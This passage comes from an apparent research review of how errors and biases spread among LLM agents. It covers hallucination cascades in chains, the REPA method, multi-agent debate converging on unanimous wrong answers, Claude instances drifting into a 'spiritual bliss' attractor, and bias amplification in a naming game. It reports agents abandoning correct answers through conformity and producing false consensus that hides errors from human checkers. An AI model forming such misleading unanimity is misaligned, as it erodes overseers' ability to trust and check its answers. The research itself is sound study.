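| Single agent with retrieved documents | 0.333 | 0.798 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.272 | 0.769 |

Only the method that added new evidence improved both the hallucination score and accuracy. When a model revised its own answer without new evidence, both fell, as they did in the chain. This fits the suspicion that repeated revision partly makes text more cautious and less informative, and that this happens even with a single agent.

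A more serious problem is that the models apparently always ran in the same order. GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers is 0.417564, exactly the average of the first-agent scores in the two kinds of chain, so it seems to have always gone first. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's average is 0.272413, identical to the third agent's score, which suggests that it always went third and leaves DeepSeek-V3 second. Jamshidi and colleagues use the same 0.272 as evidence both that LLaMA hallucinates least and that longer chains reduce hallucination. Without chains in other orders, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from being third and how much from the model itself.

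The study is therefore good evidence that errors need not grow along a chain, but weak evidence that a longer chain makes answers more accurate. Its agents could also use their own knowledge of photosynthesis to correct each other, whereas GPT-3.5 could not correct errors this way when it repeatedly rewrote news articles.

### Why the factors cannot be ranked

Putting the factors side by side shows how little they have in common.

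| Study and measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, trace level | Error in a team's traces by error in one agent's | 4.4 to 17.2 |
| Kim and colleagues, task level | A team's failure rate by one agent's | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Kim and colleagues, factual errors | A team's factual error rate by one agent's | 0.77 with checks between agents, 1.05 without |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The last agent's average score per claim by the first agent's | 0.84 for two agents, 0.64 for three |
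| *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* | The rate of false claims in the last round by the rate in the first | 0.94 without planted claims, 1.28 with them |

Kim and colleagues compare a team with a single agent, whereas the other two studies compare a late stage of a process with an early one. A team can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. If three agents start with many errors and remove half of them, their factor over time is 0.5, but they may still end up with more errors than one careful agent.

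*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) tracks bias with a different measure, the Gini coefficient, which rises as a distribution becomes more unequal. It finds that the last agent in a sequence is considerably more biased than the first. In some of its teams the agents have different roles, so a change may come from an agent's role rather than its position, a problem similar to the fixed order of models in *Hallucination Cascade*. But it also runs sequences of four agents with identical functions, which makes it easier to attribute a change to position.

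### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

A single factor for a whole team does not show where an error grew or where an agent corrected it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Wenlong Yu and colleagues use a method called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents) to measure each agent's response to an error and then calculate the team's expected behavior.

They run each task twice under the same conditions, with an error inserted in the second run. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed. It uses separate scales from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The method measures only the effect of the inserted error, so the unaltered run does not have to be correct.

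From many such pairs, REPA estimates how the inserted error and other agents' messages combine to change what each agent reads, and how a change in what the agent reads alters what it writes. Each estimate is a table of non-negative weights, one for each combination of scales, because an error of one kind can turn into another. For example, a false fact in the input might lead an agent to misreport its source. REPA then goes through the workflow from start to finish, using each agent's predicted output to calculate the next agent's input.

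An invented example shows the calculation, with all changes measured on a single scale. A researcher agent writes notes, two analysts read them, and an editor combines the analysts' reports. An error changes the researcher's input by 0.1, and the researcher passes on 90 per cent of the change, or 0.09. One analyst passes on 80 per cent of that, or 0.072, and the other passes on 50 per cent, or 0.045. The editor gives each report half the weight, so its input changes by 0.0585. It passes on 60 per cent of this, so the final report changes by about 0.035, roughly a third of the original error.

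Three changes to this example show what decides whether a workflow amplifies or corrects:

- **How agents respond.** If the editor elaborates on what it reads and has a response of 1.8 instead of 0.6, the final change is 0.105, slightly larger than the original error. The other agents behave exactly as before.
- **Where the error enters.** If it reaches only the second analyst, the original editor reduces it to 0.015.
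- **Whether output returns.** Suppose the researcher also reads the editor's last report before each new round, and takes in its change in full. With the original editor, the final change over three rounds is 0.035, 0.047 and 0.052, and it would level off at 0.054. With the elaborating editor it is 0.105, 0.216 and 0.333, and it keeps growing.

The last case is again the gain of a loop, this time calculated from the behaviour of individual agents. REPA treats each call to an agent as a new step, so a loop of three rounds becomes a longer sequence with no loop in it. It can therefore predict the result after a set number of rounds without determining whether a small error would eventually grow out of control, which is what the threshold in *From Spark to Fire* is used for.

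Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows, including a plain sequence, parallel voting, debate and a mesh. They built a 1,500-question benchmark, ErrPropBench-10. Seven of its ten parts cover subjects such as DNA, black holes and blockchain, and the other three have questions that require facts from several documents. The questions for fitting, adjusting and testing REPA came from separate sets of facts, so it could not succeed by memorizing answers.

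The researchers tested whether REPA could rank conditions from least to most susceptible to an inserted error. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation. REPA averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for the baseline, a simpler statistical method called direct regression. Knowing how each agent responds and which agents read which others' output therefore helps a lot in predicting where errors will spread.

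Even with a high rank correlation, the predicted sizes may be wrong, so REPA can order two workflows correctly without establishing whether either has a factor above 1. Its basic measure also counts any change in the output, good or bad, including when an inserted error prompts an agent to check its sources and fix an unrelated mistake. The observer therefore scores the severity of errors separately, and a different judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The equations also assume that doubling the error doubles the response, but real agents may accept a small mistake and reject an absurd one, in which case a larger error would spread less.

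The same local measurements can show which agent to help. REPA compares the decline in each agent's work with the decline expected from the agents upstream, and selects the agent with the largest unexplained decline. Giving that agent documents retrieved for the original question raised the accuracy of the final answers by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, but used 16 per cent more tokens. Some of that gain must come from the documents themselves, since retrieval also improved a single agent's accuracy in Jamshidi and colleagues' experiments.

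## Debates that settle on a wrong answer

Multi-agent debate relies on the agents' own reasoning to correct mistakes, rather than on new evidence from retrieved documents. Several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and arguments, and revise their answers. An agent that missed a step may find it in another agent's argument, but a popular or persuasive mistake can spread in the same way.

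Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the standard procedure in 2023. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, use it in this form:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent receives the question again, with its own previous answer and the other agents' answers and reasons.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two.
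4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Debating agents read one another's answers, so an agent's answer can return to it through the agents it has persuaded. Du and colleagues hoped this exchange would make answers more factual and better reasoned, even among copies of one model, and reported gains over a single model. An early worry was that similar agents would form an echo chamber, repeating and reinforcing each other's mistakes. ReConcile, a debate system from the same year, therefore used models from different families and weighted their votes by confidence.

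### What a majority can hide

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly k of them are right is C(5,k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(5−k), where C(5,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of five. Adding the chances for three, four and five gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, so the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. A larger majority is more likely to be right than a narrow one.

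| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 8.8% | 88% |
| 4 to 1 | 33.6% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 57.6% | 60% |
| All votes | 100% | 68.3% |

If the agents then debate and all adopt the majority view, the group is still right 68.3 per cent of the time, but every vote is now unanimous. The share of votes that are both unanimous and wrong rises from 1 per cent to 31.7 per cent. A person who accepted unanimous answers and checked the rest would no longer check anything. Each agent's accuracy also rises, from 60 to 68.3 per cent, so a researcher who measured only individual agents would conclude that the debate had worked.

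Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, observed nearly this pattern. Seven models from seven companies judged whether short programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. Shu ran each program on a full set of tests to determine the true answers. For the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 per cent in the first round and reached 99.3 per cent by the third. Accuracy rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Before the debate, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, but a split vote on 16 of them was a warning sign. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22 programs and unanimous on all of them.

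The study started with 600 programs. Those that dropped out because of unreadable verdicts were much more disputed than the rest, so the figures describe the easier cases.

Shu also tested how much the loss of disagreement reduced the benefit of an outside check. He replaced each judge's vote in turn with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests, for 2,037 substitutions per round. A single vote can change the majority among seven judges only when they split four to three. Substitutions made before the debate changed eight outcomes, all for the better, but those made after one round changed none. The eight changes involved only two programs, so the lost benefit was small, but the result supports running such checks before agents see each other's verdicts.

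### Theories of debate

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain the pull of the majority by assuming that a model first infers an underlying idea, such as a fact or a method of calculation, and then writes an answer that expresses it. Other agents' answers serve as evidence about which idea is right:

support after reading ∝ support before reading × P(answer 1 | idea) × P(answer 2 | idea) × …

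Each P is the agent's probability that the idea would produce that answer. Suppose an agent favours the right idea by four to one, and each wrong answer it reads is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. After two wrong answers the agent is undecided, and after five it favours the wrong idea by eight to one.

Multiplying in this way treats every answer as independent evidence. Five copies of a model with the same misconception provide little more evidence than one, but an agent that follows the rule counts all five.

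Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows without limit, what the agent writes next depends only on the idea behind them, not on the question. As the number of copies of one model grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea falls to zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception, which they define as a wrong idea that seems to fit most of the relevant questions better than the right one. The first two results are about very large groups and do not give the size of the effect among three or five agents. However, in an experiment where models read 11 answers, they became more likely to give an answer as more of the 11 contained it.

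Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, conclude instead that debate does not change an agent's chance of being right on average. They model an agent's belief as weights on the possible answers. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, then adds one unit of weight for each answer it reads, including its own. An agent with weight 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one is right 60 per cent of the time. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, it can expect three right and two wrong, which bring the weights to 6 and 4, still 60 per cent. It might read four right answers and rise to 70 per cent, or two and fall to 50, but these changes cancel out on average, so its chance of being right is what mathematicians call a martingale.

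The theorem requires that an agent's belief in the right answer match the average belief of the agents it reads, and it assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. Under these assumptions, a sound argument has no advantage over an unsound one. The theorem therefore does not rule out that real agents can recognise good reasoning.

Debate can make the group's vote less accurate even when each agent's belief is a martingale, which leaves the agent's average accuracy unchanged. In the example, all five agents read the same answers and end the round with the same belief, so their next answers are no longer independent and combining them helps less. The calculated chance that the majority is right falls from 68.3 per cent in the first vote to 66.7 per cent after one round.

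The experiments by Choi and colleagues fit this account fairly well. They tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, comparing several forms of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, the best form of debate 73.8 and the vote 76.9. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4. Debate still beat the vote on some sets, including medical questions for Qwen. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and found no consistent advantage over simpler single-agent methods.

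In a third theory, interaction can turn a slight lean into a strong one. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts models that physicists use for magnets, and predicts a sudden shift to collective bias once conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on the randomness of their answers. A textbook version with two options shows how this works:

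m(t+1) = tanh(K · m(t) + h)

Here m is the group's lean, from −1 if all agents choose option A to 1 if all choose option B. K is the strength of conformity relative to noise, h is a lone agent's lean, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. With h = 0.02, an agent alone chooses B 51 per cent of the time. At K = 0.8, the group settles with about 55 per cent choosing B, and at K = 1.2 with roughly 85 per cent. When the group's lean is small, K is the loop's gain, so the behaviour changes around K = 1.

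### How often agents abandon correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield tested ten groups of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. The questions came from CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (school and university subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
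|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy in per cent, before and after debate.

Wynn and colleagues found that debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA, although many of the differences are small enough to be chance. More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. The researchers then told the agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases they increased.

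Agents also gave up correct answers more readily in the second round than in the first. This is the clearest sign of feedback in the study, because agents that switch in one round make the majority larger in the next. But a language model may change its answer simply because someone asks it again, and counting changes does not distinguish this from the influence of other agents.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. When the agents disagreed, the researchers ran the second round in three versions, each starting from the same first answers. In one version, an agent reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. In another, it saw their answers, and in the last, it saw their reasons as well.

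| Second round | Agents that changed answer | Agents' accuracy on disputed questions | Vote's accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsider alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| See answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| See answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than a third of the agents changed their answer without seeing another agent's. Of those that kept their answer when alone, 29.3 per cent switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Hao and colleagues count only these 960 cases as conformity. In 349 of them the agent replaced a wrong answer with a correct one, in 295 it gave up a correct answer, and in 316 it exchanged one wrong answer for another.

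Full debate made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but it didn't make the majority vote more accurate. It corrected 107 group answers and made another 107 wrong, and it used 57 per cent more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without improving the vote because when one of the five agents joins a majority that is already correct, its own score improves but the group's answer stays the same.

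Seeing each other's reasons made agents more likely both to adopt correct answers and to abandon them. When another agent had the correct answer, agents that saw only answers adopted it 33.1 per cent of the time. They abandoned a correct answer of their own 24.4 per cent of the time. For agents that also saw reasons, these rates were 40.4 and 32.1 per cent. All four rates are adjusted for how many others shared an agent's first answer.

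Similar controls change how to interpret the near-unanimity among the seven judges. When Shu asked each judge to reconsider alone, unanimity rose from 43.2 to 83.6 per cent, about four-fifths of the rise in the full debate. Showing the other judges' verdicts without reasons brought it to about 90 per cent, and including the reasons added another 4.3 percentage points. When Shu showed judges randomly generated verdicts, 89.5 per cent of the changes followed the random majority. Reconsideration therefore accounts for most of the changes, while the verdicts shown to the judges influence the direction of those changes.

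This limits how much of the convergence one can attribute to runaway feedback. Judges that move to the same verdict without exchanging messages are not conforming, and their agreement is more like correlated error. In the full debate, 93 per cent of the rise in unanimity came in the first round, before a judge's effect on the others could influence that judge in turn. Agreement on a wrong verdict is still a false consensus, but it can form without a feedback loop.

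Models working alone change their answers at very different rates, so no single correction fits every study. On the benchmark that Hao and colleagues used for GPT-4o, the rate was 11.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

### Where debate helps

The largest gains come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Agents had to work out every player's role from the players' statements. They first proposed a full solution, then debated and revised the roles one player at a time. The first proposals were correct for 17.3 per cent of four-player puzzles, and the group solved 69.3 per cent after the debate. With eight players, the share rose from 3.3 to 36.0 per cent.

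GPT-5 broke ties in the final vote, which may have helped the groups. Tie-breaking cannot explain why individual agents also improved, from 35.3 to 77.1 per cent on the smallest puzzles. None of the study's six controlled variations had agents go through the players a second time on their own, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning steps rather than from the exchange between agents.

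Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.6 per cent with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rare corrections had the strongest association with a correct final solution. Agents that followed arguments another model judged to be well reasoned were right over 90 per cent of the time.

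Puzzles may suit debate because an agent can check each step of an argument against the players' statements. CommonSenseQA includes a question about what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, with both wearing out and falling apart among the options. Agents can prove little by arguing over such a question. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, debate lowered accuracy for every group on CommonSenseQA but raised it for six of the ten groups on school mathematics.

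Debate can lower accuracy even on questions with checkable answers if the agents cannot check them reliably. On simple arithmetic, Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents were 99 per cent accurate when they voted on their first answers. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent after two rounds of debate in which all agents read each other's answers, and to 67 per cent after three.

Debate also depends on some agents having the correct answer, and one may not be enough. Among the agents in Hao and colleagues' study that began with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49.2 per cent had no correct peer, and only 11.3 per cent had a correct majority among their peers. In a separate experiment, the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer. The agent was right in 5.6 per cent of cases with no correct peers, 14.0 per cent with one, 61.2 per cent with two and 89.2 per cent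 with three. Debate may help more when each agent has facts that the others lack, as in the hidden-information task in the section on coding agents.

### Different models

Using different models should make it less likely that all agents start with the same mistake. Wu, Li and Li found modest gains from mixed teams that included strong reasoners, but diversity did not make up for weak ones. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and one agent from each of two weaker models gained 5.6 percentage points on MMLU through debate. Its final score of 63.4 per cent was still far below the 82.6 per cent that GPT-4o-mini achieved alone.

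Starting with a varied group of agents also does not ensure that disagreement survives, as Shu's seven judges from seven companies show. Variety helps even less when different models share the same errors, which the section on trading agents examines.

### Choosing what agents read

Similar answers have too much influence when agents count each one separately, so Estornell and Liu remove some before the next round. They keep the answers that differ most from each other and those most relevant to the question. They also ask a model to find misconceptions in each answer, refute them and write a corrected version.

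With six copies of GPT-3.5, these changes raised accuracy on high-school MMLU questions from 74 per cent in ordinary debate to 79 per cent. With Llama-3, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 33 to 48 per cent. The gains were smaller or absent in other cases, and with Mistral, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 19 to 18 per cent. The method was compared with a single model and ordinary debate, so it is unclear whether it beats a simple vote. Some of the changes made results worse when used alone, and checking every answer for misconceptions requires many more calls to the model.

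Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train a program, DEAR, to decide before each round which agents should read which others, based on how similar their conclusions and reasoning are. A second program adjusts how random each agent's next answer will be. Both programs learn from whether past debates ended with the correct answer. The researchers report better results than existing debate methods, with fewer tokens, across four mathematical and four question-answering tasks. Similarity alone does not show which answer is right, so the programs have to rely on patterns from the training questions.

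Choi and colleagues tried two simpler rules that protect the majority's answer. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it agrees with the previous majority, and in the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30 per cent. After five rounds among Qwen agents that all read each other, the rules averaged 75.2 and 75.8 per cent accuracy, respectively. Both did better than ordinary debate, at 70.8 per cent, but worse than voting on the first answers, at 76.9 per cent. Accuracy rose to 82.9 per cent when the researchers used the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. This shows that debate produces correct answers that the first vote misses, although agents would need a way to recognise those answers in order to keep them.

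Telling agents to be more independent does not solve this problem. Hao and colleagues identified the 20% of agents most likely to adopt another's answer and gave them a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

### Overturning the majority

Some correct answers survive the debate as a minority view. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The agents ended split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right in 25.5 per cent of these cases. The majority vote was right on 74.3 per cent of all the questions, and a perfect rule for choosing between majority and minority would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

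The researchers trained a small statistical classifier to decide when to overturn the vote. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it brought new arguments and how many agents switched without giving a substantive reason. GPT-4o rates the arguments to produce some of these features. A wrong reversal cancels out a right one, so the method helps only if more than half of its reversals are right. The classifier's were right 81.2 per cent of the time, and it improved the results on all six sets of questions. When a language model read the debates and ruled on them directly, only 42.7 per cent of its reversals were right and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points, according to Shu.

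He and colleagues do not change unanimous answers, because there is no minority answer to choose. They also tune the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions, which requires similar questions with known answers.

### Abstaining when consensus is unreliable

The group can also decline to answer and refer the question to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on ten-option questions in eight subjects. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and they eventually agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 23.9 per cent of these.

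The researchers ask each agent for a probability for every option and average these probabilities instead of counting votes. They then use questions with known answers to find a cut-off that keeps the correct option about 95 per cent of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every option at or above the cut-off. If one option remains, the system gives it as the answer, and if several remain, a person chooses among them. This method, called conformal prediction, does not require the agents' stated probabilities to be accurate. After the last round, the cut-off was 26 per cent for mathematics but only 0.3 per cent for law, where correct answers sometimes received very little support. A typical law question therefore kept about seven of its ten options.

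Across all subjects, the method flagged 81.9 per cent of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and 31.9 per cent of the 3,434 unanimous correct ones. Of all unanimous answers, 14.6 per cent were wrong, compared with about 4.3 per cent of those the method did not flag. This required sending about 39 per cent of the unanimous answers to a person.

The method's results varied widely by subject. In law, it flagged 97.5 per cent of wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9 per cent of correct ones, so a person would have had to review nearly all of them. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 per cent of wrong unanimous answers. The 95 per cent guarantee holds on average across all questions, not for each subject or for the answers that the system gives on its own. It also requires that new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off and that the number of rounds be fixed in advance.

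A simpler rule, referring every question on which the top option's average probability was below 95 per cent, did about as well. It caught 79.4 per cent of wrong unanimous answers and flagged 26.8 per cent of correct ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and see their method's advantage in its guarantee and the list of plausible options it gives the reviewer. Both methods rely on the agents' probabilities still showing doubt after the agents agree on an answer, so neither will flag a wrong answer in which all the agents are confident.

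## Small biases that grow when copies of a model talk

Agents in a debate have a question to answer, which limits what they discuss. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested what happens without a set question. It connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them only loose instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". It published the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks.

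In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to effusive mutual gratitude, and later to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. One typical conversation starts with a polite offer to compare experiences as AI models and ends with the instances exchanging "Namaste" and stage directions for silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. The company had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way and had seen the same pattern in other Claude models.

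Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times on average, but one conversation contained 2,725, about 91 per cent of the total, and five in six contained none. Such an uneven count fits a loop in which each agent copies and extends the other's last message, so that most symbols never appear but one occasionally fills a conversation.

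When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, having a specific task or role made the drift less common, but the model still reached the spiritual stage within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of interactions.

### What replaced spiritual bliss

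Anthropic repeated the test on a range of its models for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. It ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long and starting with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Celebratory affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
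| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of conversations between instances of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of the conversations between instances of Claude Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself. The spiritual ending disappeared in models from the 4.5 generation onward.

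The topic changed less than these figures suggest. The uncertainty that Mythos Preview discusses is mostly about its own experiences, and it often opens by asking the other instance what its experience is like. With different categories, many of these conversations could have counted as being about consciousness. The 72 per cent is also not comparable with the 90 to 100 per cent from 2025, which included any conversation that explored consciousness, even if it was not the main topic.

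The loss of direction persisted across the models. Some conversations began with a small project the instances invented, but this structure faded within a few turns. In one, two instances of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine, wrote a sonnet about it, and then tried to say goodbye. They kept exchanging farewells even after each had promised to let the other have the last word.

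The tables of contents in several later Anthropic system cards, including those for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September), list no section on such conversations.

Models other than Claude also reach this attractor. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted conversations into six phases, ending with "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". It reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached these last two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there.

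This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that the spiritual ending had disappeared by the 4.5 generation. The results may differ partly because the phases are broader than Anthropic's categories. Two agents that send each other single emoji might count as reaching "symbolic compression", whereas Anthropic lists emoji exchanges as a separate ending. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which assigned the phases, was also one of the models tested.

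### Why the conversations drift

The writer Scott Alexander attributes the drift to a small bias that compounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, he compares it to an experiment by Gene Kogan, who gave ChatGPT a well-known photograph and asked it hundreds of times to generate the same scene five seconds later. Eventually every person became a grotesque caricature of a black person, and everything else in the picture disappeared. Asking for an exact copy each time had the same result. Alexander suggests that the model has a slight bias towards adding diversity, too small to notice in one picture, and that each new picture builds on the last.

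Claude's corresponding bias, in his account, comes from its character. Anthropic trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the person who best fits that description is "kind of a hippie". The bias would not show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but two copies talking to each other share it, so neither corrects the other. A user's questions would cancel part of the drift each turn, keeping the gain below one, but two copies on their own may cancel none of it. Alexander presents this as a theory.

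Compounding explains the later part of these conversations better than the start. The instances of Opus 4 began discussing consciousness almost at once in nearly every conversation, so that bias was strong from the beginning. They moved from philosophy to bliss more gradually. Conversations that ended after seven turns usually didn't reach bliss, as one would expect if the drift needs time to build up.

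The setup of the conversation may also matter. Two assistants with no user, no task and no way to leave must keep replying after they have run out of things to say. Their instructions give them no topic, so the obvious subjects are themselves and their situation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that prompts which keep a model's attention on its own processing reliably lead GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe subjective experience. These descriptions were also more alike across model families than those in the control conditions. The paper links this to the spiritual bliss conversations. The descriptions show that a self-referential prompt can push quite different models towards similar language, but they don't establish that a model has any experience.

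Another test by Anthropic shows that a conversation can become strange without a second copy of the model. A user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi". After about seven confused replies, the model usually began something entertaining, such as an animal story, and elaborated on it over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the escalation must have come from the model building on its own earlier replies.

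A third explanation is that developers train assistants to be agreeable, responding warmly and constructively to what a person says. When two assistants talk, each tends to praise the other's message and repeat it in a slightly stronger form. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, an instance of Opus 4 writes that the two have traced an arc "from uncertainty to cosmic participation". A human user might have asked what that meant, but the other instance repeats the phrase and adds that they have become "living proof" of the nature of consciousness.

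These explanations are compatible. A leaning could set the direction of the drift, agreement could make it grow, and the lack of a task could remove anything that would stop it. Researchers could measure how much each contributes by changing one at a time:

- **Leaning.** Start the same pair of models on unrelated subjects, such as flatworm genetics or tax law. If a shared leaning is responsible, the conversations should still end in the same place. Giving the model a different leaning through training should move the ending.
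- **Shape.** Keep the model the same, but give it a task, a way to leave or a partner that always sends the same message. If the shape is responsible, these changes should stop the drift, and different models in the same setting should drift alike.
- **Agreeableness.** Pair the model with a partner trained to question vague claims, or compare versions of it from before and after its training as an assistant. If agreement drives the growth, the sceptical partner should slow it even on the same subject.

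*Worldviews in Large Language Models* found that conversations from the same model ended up similar even when they started from different prompts, with some overlap between models. Anthropic used the same setting for all its models and got different themes. Both findings suggest that the model largely determines the theme. But every generation of Claude tended to end in repetition, which suggests that the repetition comes from the structure of the conversation. The effect of agreeableness is harder to assess because successive models differ in many other ways, including how well they detect their own repetition.

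Letting the instances leave may have ended conversations before the drift had time to build up, or it may have prevented drift that begins only when a conversation continues past its natural end. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making some of the finished conversations continue.

### How a group chooses a word

Free conversation is hard to analyse because so much changes from one message to the next. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, reduce the exchange to a single word. They use the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise without anyone choosing them for the group:

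1. Two agents, chosen at random from the group, each pick one of two words at the same time.
2. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees the other's choice and remembers its last five encounters.
4. Another random pair plays, and the game continues until nearly all recent choices match or the group reaches a time limit.

No agent sees the whole group, and the instructions do not mention a group. An agent's individual bias is its preference when its memory is empty. The collective bias is the share of groups that settle on each word.

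There are only 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters, so Flint and colleagues could give a model each history, record the probability that it would pick each word, and simulate large groups without calling the model again. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". All agents in a group used the same model.

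With 24 agents, interaction amplified some existing biases, created new ones, and reversed others. A preference for "Mexican" over "American" grew stronger. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" mostly settled on "African", and agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. Individual agents had nearly identical tendencies on "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

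Alexander's theory describes only amplification. A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice and its response to other agents are separate tendencies. Suppose agents choose word A 60 per cent of the time at first. After meeting an agent that chose A, they choose A 70 per cent of the time, but after meeting one that chose B, they choose B 90 per cent of the time. If x is the share choosing A, its next value is:

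0.7 · x + 0.1 · (1 − x)

The share choosing A falls from 60 per cent to 46, then to 38 and 33, and levels off at 25. The group ends up favouring B because its agents switch to B more readily than to A. A test of single agents with empty memories would detect only the initial preference for A.

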